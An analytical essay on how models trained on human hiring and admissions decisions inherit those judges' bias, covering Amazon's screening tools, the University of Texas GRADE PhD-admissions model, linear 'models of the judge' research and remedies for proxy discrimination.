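A leaked internal Amazon paper from 2021 described a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022), which drew on reporting by Vox's Recode, the tool looked for applicants whose résumés resembled those of high-performing employees and could send them to an interview without involving a recruiter. Analytics India Magazine's *Amazon's Sexist Hiring Bot is Back with a Twist* says the training data included employees' performance reviews, their résumés and the assessments they took when they applied. Amazon had reportedly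 already used the tool to hire software developers and technical program managers, among others.

We know roughly that the label for this tool was good performance at work. That is closer to what an employer wants than a recruiter's opinion of a résumé, but performance reviews are also judgments, usually made by managers, and a manager who underrates women would pass that bias on to the model. Amazon also has no reviews of the people it turned down, so the labels cover only people it hired.

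Whether the model penalizes women also depends largely on whom it compares the good employees with. If it compares them with weaker employees, a mostly male workforce need not lead to a penalty. But a model that only selects people who resemble the good employees could penalize women, as in the example where even fair recruiters hired 80 men and 20 women.

The paper claimed that the tool's precision was comparable to the manual process's and that it showed no adverse impact. Precision is the share of the people a tool selects who turn out to be good choices. It ignores good applicants the tool passes over, so recruiters who overlooked many capable women could still have high precision, and so could a program that copied them. Adverse impact usually means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, so that claim is more relevant, but the press accounts give no figures to support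 it.

### Amazon's own account

In an undated description of its hiring tools, Amazon says machine learning can move some applicants forward for certain roles without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. Recruiters review all the others. This is a safeguard because the tool can't reject anyone on its own, but the people it advances may fill interview places that others would have had. Amazon says it monitors results by gender and race, and that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the tool, but it publishes no numbers.

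In a newer account, apparently from late 2025, Amazon says it has technology that judges how well candidates fit particular roles at the initial screening. It says candidates who reach an interview this way are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round of interviews than candidates evaluated without the technology. A success rate of 25%, for example, would rise to 31%.

That would be a useful improvement, and it suggests that the newer technology works far better than the near-random models of 2015. However, Amazon's own interviewers judge success, so a screening tool that shared their biases would do well by sending them the kind of people they already liked. The figure also covers only people who reached an interview, and Amazon does not break it down by sex or race.

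Amazon now sells hiring software to other companies. Greg Bensinger of Reuters reported that in April 2026 it introduced Connect Talent, which interviews candidates by voice and prepares notes for recruiters. Quartz (2026) reports that recruiters receive scores and transcripts without names or résumés. They therefore wouldn't see the word "women's" on a résumé, but according to the *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, they can play back the interviews, and a voice often reveals a person's sex.

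The AI scores the candidates before recruiters make the final decision. AWS says the assessments draw on decades of Amazon's hiring data and are meant to predict how well candidates will do. AWS does not say whether that data records whom Amazon chose or how well those people later performed.

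## What does the published Texas admissions model add?

Nobody outside Amazon knows what label its models learned from, but the label is public for GRADE, which the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used to sort PhD applicants. Its creators, the graduate student Austin Waters and the professor Risto Miikkulainen, trained it to predict whether the department's committee would admit an applicant, and they published a full description of it (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013). GRADE was therefore certainly a model of the judges, but it is much less clear whether those judges had a bias for it to copy.

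The department had received about 200 PhD applications a year in the early 1990s, and the number had since almost tripled. At least two professors read each file and scored it from 0 to 5, and a full review took 10 to 30 minutes. By 2013 this process would have required about 1,400 reviews and 700 hours.

### From an application to a score

Waters and Miikkulainen trained GRADE on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labeled "admitted" or "rejected". They turned each application into 427 numerical features. Many were answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's grades fell in the top 40%. They counted how often each word appeared in the recommendation letters and compressed the counts into 50 numbers. They left out the applicant's statement because it did not improve the predictions, and left out publications and awards because they could not reliably extract them.

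The applicants had attended 714 different institutions, too many for each to have its own weight. GRADE instead represented a college by its past odds of admission, the ratio of applicants the committee had admitted to those it had rejected. A college with few past applicants got an estimate close to the average for rarely seen colleges. For example, if that average were 10% and counted as much as ten past applicants, a college with five admissions out of ten would get an estimate of 30%, halfway between 10% and its own record of 50%. GRADE also used a survey in which the department's professors sorted colleges into "elite", "good" and "other". Both measures recorded the department's opinion of a college rather than how well its graduates did in the PhD program.

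GRADE used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(admit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The fitting procedure looked for the weights that minimized this sum:

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of all the weights)

The second part is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. A feature keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Statisticians call this method the lasso. It left GRADE with 58 of 427 features, few enough for a person to read through.

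The most predictive features included undergraduate grades, the quantitative score on the GRE, a standardized test, and the past admission odds of applicants from the same last college. Letters with words such as "best" and "research" predicted admission, while "good" and "programming" predicted rejection. Applicants in machine learning or robotics had a lower chance because the department received many strong applications there. The label therefore depended on how many students each research area could take, as well as on the committee's view of an applicant's quality.

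### The 2013 season

GRADE converted each probability into a score like the ones reviewers gave. The department then used the scores to decide how much attention each of the year's 588 applications would get:

| GRADE's score | Applications | Forecast | Reviewer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | likely admit | quick check |
| Above 3.83 and up to 4.4 | 148 | possible admit | full review |
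| 3.83 or below | 413 | likely reject | quick check |

In a quick check, the reviewer looked for things GRADE could not account for, such as publications or an unusual college. Reviewers who agreed with GRADE's score did not need to enter a score themselves, but those who disagreed had to do a full review. The committee gave 103 files, mostly borderline cases, to a second round of reviewers, and then met to make the final decisions.

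The committee admitted 92 people. The paper reports 546 rejections, but this must be a mistake for 496, which fits both the total and the stated rejection rate of 84.4%. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the decisions correctly, about 16 more decisions than the 84.4% it would have got right by predicting rejection for everyone. Waters and Miikkulainen point to a more useful result, which is that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. It could identify only about a tenth of the admitted applicants without including anyone the committee rejected.

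With GRADE, full reviews fell from 2.06 per applicant in 2011 to 0.616, a drop that the paper puts at 71%, and estimated reviewing time fell by 74%, from 549 hours to 145. These figures exclude 150 reviews that the paper considers unnecessary, done by committee members who did not follow the chair's instructions. Including them would shrink the reductions to about 58% and 64%. The estimate of 549 hours also assumes that reviews would have taken longer without GRADE's help.

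GRADE's score was within 0.2 points of the human score on 40% of files, while human reviewers came that close to one another on 50.3%. The 40% probably covers only files that a reviewer scored, which were mostly the harder ones. It can't cover the whole pool, because reviewers accepted GRADE's score on 362 files after only a check, and the paper treats the human score for those files as equal to GRADE's. Those files alone would put agreement above 60%. Reviewers could see GRADE's score before they entered their own, so even the 40% agreement was not fully independent.

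### Does zero weight mean no bias?

Waters and Miikkulainen did not normally give GRADE an applicant's gender, ethnicity or national origin. When they added these features as an experiment, GRADE gave all three zero weight. Waters and Miikkulainen concluded that the department's decisions "are based on academic merit". Miikkulainen argued the same in The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), saying that reviewers had not used these features in their decisions.

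This doesn't follow, because the penalty can produce a zero even when reviewers are biased. Take a feature that equals 1 for women and 0 for men. The model uses its other features to estimate each woman's chance of admission, and adding up these chances gives the number of women it expects the committee to admit. The weight on gender stays at zero whenever

|women admitted − women expected| ≤ λ

If λ were 5 and the expected number of women were 40, the weight would be zero for any actual number from 35 to 45. The paper does not report λ, so we don't know how large a gap would still have given a weight of zero.

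A much larger bias could also go unnoticed if other features already accounted for it. Suppose the committee undervalues graduates of a women's college and admits 2 out of 40, although it would have admitted 8 out of 40 equally good applicants from elsewhere. GRADE would learn to associate that college with poor odds and correctly predict that very few of these women would get in. Adding gender would hardly improve the predictions, so its weight could be zero even though the committee had treated these women unfairly. Inside Higher Ed quoted critics who raised this possibility for women's colleges and historically Black universities.

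Statisticians know this behavior of the lasso well. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) explains that when several features are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep only one of them. Cameron (2019), in *Machine Learning in Economics*, warns that the lasso can predict well without picking the "correct" variables. GRADE, for example, gave zero weight to grades from graduate school. Professors choosing PhD students probably did care how applicants had done in a master's program, and the weight was probably zero because other features carried much of the same information or because too few applicants had such grades for them to matter.

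The argument from zero weight is weakest for national origin. The name of a college usually reveals its country, and GRADE also used applicants' residency status. If the committee was harder on applicants from a particular country, the model could have reproduced most of that bias through the low odds it gave that country's colleges. *Diversity dilemmas* (Kalhor, Zeraati and Bahrak, 2023) studied about 14,000 graduate students at 25 leading computer science programs in North America and found bias by nationality but not by gender. Its data covered students, not all applicants, so it is only modest evidence of how committees in the field treat applicants.

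For gender, Waters and Miikkulainen have a better case. A model with no weight on gender could hardly reproduce a heavy penalty on all women unless its other features revealed who was a woman, and GRADE's more basic features may have revealed little. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examined about 9,000 applications to a master's program at a large American university. Given one man and one woman chosen at random, a model using features such as country, research interests and test scores could tell which was which only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If GRADE's features revealed equally little about gender, a large bias against women would probably have led the model to give gender a weight.

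However, GRADE also used letters, which can reveal more. Isley and colleagues could identify gender almost perfectly from the full text of applications, though GRADE's 50 numbers preserved far less detail. GRADE also dropped very common words, probably including "he" and "she". *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 3,868 letters for master's applicants in computer science and data science, and found differences by gender and country. The letters for women were on average more positive and specific, so a model that rewarded strong letters could have helped women in that sample.

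Research area could also have worked in women's favor, so not every proxy in the model necessarily harmed them. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes machine learning as more male-dominated than fields such as human-computer interaction, and GRADE gave machine learning applicants a lower chance of admission.

A model can still treat men and women unequally when its inputs are only weak proxies for gender. In the data that Lipton and colleagues used, men and women had almost the same admission rate. The researchers added bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, then trained a logistic regression without gender as an input. The model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The researchers do not report the ratio for a model trained on the original labels, so the added bias may not explain the whole gap.

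The zero weights are thus some evidence against a large, uniform penalty on women and much weaker evidence about nationality. They can't show that decisions rested on merit. A committee could ignore gender and ethnicity and still overrate applicants from elite colleges, and GRADE would have learned to do the same. To test for merit, the department would have needed evidence from outside the committee, such as how its admitted students later performed.

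### When the model's scores became human decisions

GRADE was trained on final decisions, not reviewers' scores, but its own scores could still influence later labels. If a reviewer accepted GRADE's low score for an applicant after a quick check, the committee would normally reject the applicant, and the department's database would record the committee's rejection. A later version of GRADE would learn from that label exactly as it learned from a rejection after two full reviews, although a check took only about a fifth as long as a review. Developers face a similar problem when AI models supply some of the ratings used to train a reward model.

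GRADE had begun to influence its own training data on a small scale before 2013. In the 2012 trial, each file first got one full review, and the committee looked no further if both GRADE and the reviewer favored rejection. That year's decisions then became part of the training data. The effect was probably limited, because reviewers could not see GRADE's scores and so formed their own opinions. But some applicants lost a second reader who might have disagreed with the first.

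In 2013 the reviewers could see the scores, and they accepted those of 362 applicants (62%) after only a check. This could reinforce itself through the college odds. With the invented average from earlier, GRADE would estimate a 6.7% admission rate for a college whose five past applicants were all rejected. If three more people applied, received low scores and were rejected after a quick check, the estimate would fall to 5.6%. The next applicant from that college would be at a greater disadvantage, even if one of the three had deserved a place.

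Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far such a process can go. In their setup, people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k, and the model then trains on all the data so far. If the bias of a newly trained model never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the total bias added over time can't exceed

δ × (m + k) / m

Fresh human labels therefore limit the damage. If we count the 362 checked files as labeled by GRADE and the other 226 as labeled by people, the limit is 2.6 times δ. Counting them this way probably overstates GRADE's influence, because a reviewer could overrule it. The formula also assumes the mix of applicants stays the same.

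The size of δ depends partly on how a model handles uncertain cases. Suppose the committee has admitted one in ten applicants with a certain kind of record. A strict cutoff would place all ten among the likely rejects, and unless a reviewer intervened, none of them would be recorded as admitted in the next year's data. GRADE's quick checks were supposed to catch the applicants the committee would have admitted, but this depended largely on whether reviewers were willing to disagree with the model.

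Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that a low score from an algorithm would inevitably bias the way a reviewer looked at a file. Some experiments on other tasks support him. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labeling transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked without its suggestions, and 71.5% when they could see them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar shift among 410 annotators. The models in that study appeared much more accurate when tested against labels made with their suggestions than against labels from people who had worked alone.

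On the other hand, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* found no evidence that admissions reviewers respond to arbitrary variation in algorithmic scores. Its setting is closer to GRADE's, but its scores served only as rough signals, and every applicant still received a holistic human review. GRADE's reviewers had a stronger reason to go along with a score, because disagreeing meant doing a full review. Even so, they went beyond a quick check on 78 of the 440 files marked for one.

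At Texas, reviewers often confirmed the model's score. One way to weaken the loop is to have people score files themselves. Virginia Tech now has an AI model as one of two readers of applicants' short essays, according to Fortune (2025), and the university says it uses the model only to confirm the human reader's score.

It is not clear how often the department retrained GRADE. Waters and Miikkulainen expected the training data to grow every year and suggested that future committees could give an even larger share of files only a quick check. When The Register asked whether applicants knew that the university stored their data to retrain the system, the university declined to answer. If the department retrained GRADE, later versions learned partly from decisions that earlier versions had influenced. Otherwise, GRADE was still scoring applicants in 2019 by what the committee had wanted from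 2009 to 2012.

### The withdrawal

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, but the public learned of this only in December. On November 30, Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticized the system on Twitter. The next day, while Waters and Miikkulainen were speaking about GRADE at a University of Maryland event, the Texas department tweeted that it had phased the system out because it knew such systems could encode bias.

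In a statement published by Texas Standard, the university's graduate school gave a different reason, saying that changes in data and software had made GRADE increasingly difficult to maintain. It added that GRADE had never made admissions decisions, because at least one professor evaluated applicants at each stage.

Both reasons may be true, but both were given months after the decision, when the department was already being criticized. The 2013 paper had described GRADE as cheap to run and said one part-time graduate student could maintain it. That counts slightly against the university's reason, although software that is easy to maintain when new can be a burden seven years later. In its tweet, the department mentioned only a potential for bias and did not say that anyone had found any.

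GRADE's effects, such as how its scores differed between demographic groups, may never have been audited. Manish Raghavan, then a PhD candidate at Cornell who studied bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that there seemed to have been no effort to do so. Waters and Miikkulainen reported the zero weights but published no scores, error rates or admission rates by gender or ethnicity.

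Such an audit is feasible. Prakash (2025), in *Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems*, trained a neural network on graduate admissions data from a large university's computer science department and compared its results across groups. The network substantially amplified existing disparities by gender and citizenship. GRADE was a different kind of model trained on different data, so it may have behaved better or worse. To find out, the Texas department would have needed to run a similar comparison on its own records from 2013 to 2019.

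## Why does a model that agrees with its judges keep their bias?

Decades before GRADE, psychologists fitted formulas to experts' decisions and found that the formulas often predicted later outcomes better than the experts did. Researchers call this method bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name. The reason it works also explains why it preserves a judge's bias.

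### The formula that beats its own judge

Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) reanalyzed an experiment in which 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. They rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, using each patient's scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. The patients already had diagnoses, so Goldberg could check the ratings. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, with the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to fit the models.

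The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The gain was small but very consistent, with 25 of the 29 models outperforming the psychologists they imitated. Models fitted to half the patients and tested on the other half outperformed their psychologists just as often. Even models fitted to a tenth of the patients did so in 72% of the comparisons.

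Goldberg explained the gain with an equation for a judge's accuracy. It multiplies three numbers: how well the judge's weights match the best possible ones (0.68 for the typical psychologist), how well any weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis (0.46), and how consistently the judge applies those weights (0.77). It then adds a little for whatever the judge knows that a weighted sum can't express:

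judge's accuracy = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + about 0.04 = about 0.28

model's accuracy = 0.68 × 0.46 = about 0.31

The model loses the extra 0.04 but gains more by being perfectly consistent, because noise makes the psychologist's own ratings less accurate.

Replacing judges with a model of them gains little when their judgments contain little noise. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, much of their individual noise canceled out, and the average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

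Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found the same effect in graduate admissions in 1971. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes how professors in his department rated 111 students who had entered the program between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's original scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ratings. Scores from a model of the committee, based on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college, had a correlation of 0.25.

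The Oregon figures are shaky. The committee had changed its rating scale over the years, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to check its scores. He also had ratings only for people the committee had admitted, a problem known as selective labels. The committee may have been better at spotting hopeless applicants than at ranking the ones it let in.

Other studies gave similar results, however. Dawes compared five tasks, and in each one the models of the judges were on average more accurate than the judges. The numbers are correlations with the correct answer or later outcome:

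| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

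Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72% of the new models were more accurate than the officers they modeled.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) later combined 35 studies and also found the models more accurate than the judges overall. It found no clear evidence that the result depended on whether the judges were experts or novices. There were more exceptions than the one Dawes knew of. When clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from Rorschach inkblot results, their estimates' correlations with the true scores were 0.14 to 0.19 higher than their models'. Managers predicting which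 life insurance salesmen would succeed were also more accurate than their models. A model of a judge is usually more accurate than the judge, but it can be less accurate when the judge knows things the model doesn't capture.

### Why the formula works, and what it keeps

Dawes first thought that a model extracts the judge's valid principles and leaves out the lapses, as long as the lapses are not "systematically related to the variables the decision maker is considering". He quotes this condition in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972).

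Bias breaks this condition because it depends on what is in the file. A tutor with a headache marks down whoever comes next, whatever their file contains, but a tutor who undervalues women makes an error in the same direction whenever the file shows a woman. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish this habit from a valid principle, because both are regular patterns in the decisions. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from two other psychologists, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who wrote in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

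By 1972 Dawes had also changed his mind about the valid principles. He wrote "I was wrong" after an assistant built 10,000 models for each task with random weights. The assistant made sure only that each weight had the right sign, so that higher grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favor. On average, the random models did better than the models of the judges in three of the five tasks and worse in two. Models that gave every feature the same weight did better than both in all five.

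A model of the judges can be more accurate than they are without capturing much of their expertise, as long as it is consistent and most of its weights have the right sign. An admissions office that found its program more accurate than its tutors would learn that the tutors were inconsistent, but it would have little reason to conclude that the program's weights were good or free of the tutors' prejudices.

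### The same penalty without the noise

The bootstrapping studies measured how accurate the models were, not whether they disadvantaged any group. A simple equation can show what happens to a group that the judges undervalue:

judge's score = merit − b × group + noise

Here "group" equals 1 for people in the undervalued group and 0 for everyone else, and b is the size of the penalty. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the imaginary college, which interviews the top quarter this year. Merit has the same distribution among men and women, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of applicants are within one point of the average. The tutors take half a point off every woman's score (b = 0.5), and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.7.

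The college replaces the tutors with a perfect model of them, one that has learned exactly how they weigh merit and sex and has no noise. Such a model could have learned from interview decisions alone, because the chance of an interview rises steadily with merit minus the penalty. The results are:

| Who chooses the 250 | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Correlation of scores with merit |
|---|---|---|---|
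| The tutors | 31% | 19% | 0.80 |
| A perfect model of the tutors | 33% | 17% | 0.97 |
| The tutors with their noise but no bias | 25% | 25% | 0.82 |

The model is much better than the tutors at judging merit, but it selects only 86 women for interview, while the tutors selected 93.

The gap widens because noise had made the penalty smaller relative to the spread of scores. Within each sex, the tutors' scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.7²), or about 1.22, so a half-point penalty is 0.41 standard deviations. Without the noise, the standard deviation is 1 and the penalty is 0.5 standard deviations. Noise had moved some women above the cutoff and some men below it.

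The change can be drastic for individual applicants. If a man and a woman both have a merit of 0.8, which places them in the top quarter, the tutors would interview the man with a probability of 62% and the woman with a probability of 34%. The model requires a merit of about 0.45 from men and 0.95 from women, so it would certainly interview the man and reject the woman, and it would reject her again if she reapplied with the same file.

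A real program usually has less information about an applicant's merit than the tutors do, which can make the gap much wider. Suppose the program's files leave out part of what the tutors know, so its estimates of merit have a standard deviation of only 0.6. If the files still show who is a woman, and the missing information is unrelated to sex, the half-point penalty is now 0.83 standard deviations. The program would interview 37.5% of the men and 12.5% of the women. A program that copies biased judges' penalty exactly can thus treat a group considerably worse than the judges did if it has less information about merit.

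These percentages depend on the numbers chosen, but the model copies the bias whatever those numbers are. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved a more general result using the example of police officers who apply a lower bar for searching African Americans. They considered a model that predicts the officers' decisions from recorded facts, including race. As the officers' bias increases, the model's predicted chance that an African American with given characteristics will be searched rises or stays the same. The proof does not require merit or noise to follow any particular distribution.

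### Why an agreement rate doesn't show the bias

Suppose 2,000 people apply and the judges wrongly refuse 60 of them because of bias. A program agrees with the judges on 1,900 of the files (95%) and disagrees on 100. If it has copied the bias, all 60 wrongful refusals are among the 1,900 agreements. Staff who reviewed every disagreement to find the program's mistakes would never open those 60 files.

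If a second program made the same decisions but also selected those 60 people for interview, it would match the judges on only 92% of files, or 89% if it had to reject 60 others to keep the number of interviews the same. An agreement test counts each correction of the judges' decisions as an error, so a college that picked the program with the higher rate would choose the biased one. Even an exact measurement of the 90 to 95% agreement at St George's could not have shown that its program was fair.

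The two kinds of program may be hard to tell apart, because noise causes most of the disagreements. In the worked example, the perfect model of the tutors would agree with them on 85% of the files, and a program that ranked applicants purely by merit would agree with them on 84%. The difference is about 11 files in 1,000, even though the first program interviews women at about half the rate of men and the second treats them equally.

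If the tutors reread the same files with fresh noise, they would make the same decision about 80% of the time, which is lower than either program's rate of agreement with them. The college could truthfully report that its program agreed with the tutors more often than they agreed with themselves, whether it used the biased program or the fair one. Comparing the two rates is a reasonable test of whether a program has learned to imitate its judges, but an error that all the judges share can't lower either rate.

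Accuracy is not a very sensitive test of bias either. In the table, removing the tutors' noise raises the correlation with merit from 0.80 to 0.97, while removing their bias and keeping the noise raises it only to 0.82. A penalty that denies dozens of women an interview therefore barely affects the overall correlation. The college couldn't calculate that correlation anyway, because the merit scores are assumed for the example.

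### Taking the group out of the data

The college might respond by deleting the applicants' sex before fitting the model. Suppose the files still contain one proxy for sex. 80% of the women list dance among their activities, compared with 20% of the men. Dancing has nothing to do with merit, and the tutors don't care about it, but they take half a point off every woman's score.

Four fifths of the applicants who list dance are women, so people in this set lose 0.4 points on average. Only a fifth of those who don't list it are women, and they lose 0.1 on average. The fitting procedure can't see sex, but it can see that applicants who dance score 0.3 points lower than equally good applicants who don't. It therefore gives dance a weight of −0.3. In general, for a proxy that is unrelated to merit and varies as much as the group does,

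weight on the proxy = −b × r

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the group. Here r is 0.6, and 0.5 × 0.6 gives the 0.3. If the proxy varies more or less than the group, the weight changes in scale, but the proxy still takes on a larger part of the penalty the more closely it tracks the group.

The penalty is also less accurate than before. A woman who doesn't dance now isn't penalized, and a man who does dance loses 0.3 points because the tutors undervalue women. The average gap between men and women is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.18 points, which equals b × r². With this one proxy, the model interviews 28% of the men and 22% of the women, which is still unfair but clearly better than the results from the tutors or the model that could see sex. Leaving out the attribute can help a good deal when the proxies are weak.

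Real files contain many proxies, and their effects add up. When none of them is related to merit, the average gap is b × R², where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that all the features together account for. Adding a second activity that also splits men and women 20 to 80, and is otherwise unconnected to dance, raises R² from 0.36 to 0.53 and the gap to 0.26. If the features identify a person's sex almost perfectly, as Isley and colleagues found for the full text of applications, R² is close to 1 and deleting the sex field barely reduces the gap.

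Removing proxies one by one reduces the bias less than expected, because refitting the model shifts some of the removed proxy's weight onto those that remain. If the college deletes one of the two activities and refits the model, the weight on the other grows in magnitude from 0.22 to 0.30. The gap falls from 0.26 to 0.18, or about a third, although half the proxies are gone. Neutralizing particular terms, as Amazon did, has this weakness too, at least if anyone refits the model afterwards. Overlap between features is also why GRADE's zero weights proved so little.

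Removing a proxy for group membership can increase the disparity between groups. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation with three features, two of which carried information about a person's group. Removing one of these two and refitting the model raised the paper's measure of disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%. The case is artificial, because the researchers built the data so that the outcome depended on how those two features combined. But real features can also combine in ways that someone looking at them one at a time would miss.

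The same algebra applies when a model predicts outcomes rather than decisions. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article on risk scores in criminal justice, gives an example with 50 Black and 50 white defendants. In it, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. A model that uses race adds 54.1 percentage points to a defendant's predicted chance of missing a court date if they have a criminal record, and 33.0 points if they are Black. Without race as an input, the model adds 70.7 points for a criminal record. The extra 16.6 points come from race, and they raise the predicted risk of everyone with a record, including white defendants.

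### Scoring everyone at the same value

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a different remedy, which uses the protected attribute. The college would fit the model with sex included, then give every applicant the same value for sex when it calculates the scores.

In the example, the fitting procedure can now see that women who dance and women who don't both lose half a point, and that men lose nothing either way. It gives sex a weight of −0.5 and dance a weight of zero. To score next year's applicants, the college enters 0.5 for everyone, which is the average when half the applicants are women. Every applicant loses a quarter of a point, the ranking depends only on merit, and men and women both have a 25% chance of an interview:

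| Model | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex included | 33% | 17% |
| Sex left out, two proxies in the files | 29% | 21% |
| Sex left out, one proxy in the files | 28% | 22% |
| Sex included in fitting, same value for everyone in scoring | 25% | 25% |

Any common value would give the same ranking in a linear model like this one. The average also keeps the overall level of the scores about right, which matters if the college wants to read them as predictions.

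This works because the model attaches the penalty to sex rather than to the proxies during fitting, and the college then applies that penalty equally to everyone. The proxies stay in the model, along with any useful information they carry. A college that deleted every feature associated with sex might have almost nothing left to judge applicants by. Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from a system for profiling unemployed workers, and report that it removes proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than a ban on the contentious variables.

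The method doesn't equalize groups' average scores when their other features differ. In the example with 100 defendants, leaving race out gives an average predicted risk of 67% for Black defendants and 32% for white defendants. Fitting the model with race, then scoring everyone with race set to its average value, narrows the gap to 64% and 37%. The remaining gap comes from differences in criminal records, which the method treats as legitimate information.

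There are also practical and legal obstacles. The college has to know its past applicants' sex, which it may not have recorded. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* explains that most commentators believe American law bars official algorithms from using race as an input. The article supports Pope and Sydnor's approach because that approach uses race only to estimate the other weights, and an individual's race has no effect on their own score.

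The method is also least reliable when the proxies are very strong. If the other features predict an applicant's sex almost perfectly, they will be wrong about very few applicants, so it takes a lot of data to estimate how much of the penalty belongs to sex and how much to the proxies. A method such as the lasso, which GRADE used, might leave much of the penalty on the proxies because it keeps the weights small.

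### When the judges penalize the proxy itself

So far the tutors have penalized women, and the model has penalized dance because it tracks sex. Now suppose that they treat men and women alike but think dance is frivolous and take off half a point whenever an applicant lists it. Their scores follow a different equation:

judge's score = merit − c × dance + noise

With c at 0.5, a perfect model of these tutors selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women for interview. Including sex when fitting the model doesn't change this, because the tutors treat a man and a woman the same if both dance or neither does. Sex gets a weight of zero and dance keeps its weight of −0.5, so giving everyone the same value for sex after fitting leaves the gap unchanged.

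British medical schools probably penalized 1990 applicants with non-European surnames for the surname itself, since ethnic origin made no further difference to their chances. If a school had fitted a model to those decisions with ethnic origin as an input, and then scored every applicant with that input set to its average, the model would still have penalized non-European surnames.

Judges may also have both habits, a penalty for the group and another for the proxy:

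judge's score = merit − b × group − c × proxy + noise

A model fitted with group membership as an input estimates the group penalty, b, separately from the proxy penalty, c. Scoring everyone as if they belonged to the same group then removes b. But c remains, and it lowers scores more in whichever group has the proxy more often. Leaving group membership out of the fit is worse, because the proxy's weight then includes part of b as well as c.

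A single weight for the group also assumes that the judges take the same amount off everyone in it. They might instead give women less credit than men for the same excellent letter, so the best female applicants would lose the most. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* suggests another method that could help, fitting the model only to white people's records and then applying it to everyone. The college could similarly fit its model to the tutors' decisions about men and score women by the same weights. But if the tutors also marked down men who dance, the model would learn that penalty and apply it to four times as many women as men.

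The tutors' decisions alone can't show whether a penalty for dance is a prejudice. The tutors might be right that applicants who list dance tend to neglect their studies, in which case the weight carries information about merit. Because a fair weight and an unfair one can produce exactly the same labels, only outside evidence, such as the dancers' later results, could distinguish them.

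## When does training on biased decisions not reproduce the bias?

If the college trains its program on students' later results instead of the tutors' decisions, the tutors' bias against women can even lead the program to favor women. Rambachan and Roth treat "bias in, bias out" as folk wisdom, and their main theorem describes a situation in which the bias reverses.

### How a higher bar can reverse the bias

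In the hiring version of their model, a manager estimates how productive each applicant would be and hires those who clear a bar:

hire if expected productivity ≥ c + τ × group

As in the equation for the tutors, "group" is 1 for the disfavored applicants, and τ is the extra productivity the manager demands from them. The manager also notices things that nobody records, such as how an applicant comes across in conversation. The company later learns how productive its hires are. A data scientist uses these selective labels to train a model that predicts productivity from the recorded facts, including group membership.

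As the prejudice τ grows, members of the disfavored group need stronger unrecorded qualities to get hired, so those who are hired tend to perform better than their files would suggest. The model is trained on their files and performance but not on the unrecorded qualities, so it predicts similar performance for others in the group with similar files. Rambachan and Roth prove that the model's predictions for the group rise or stay the same as τ increases, and they call this bias reversal.

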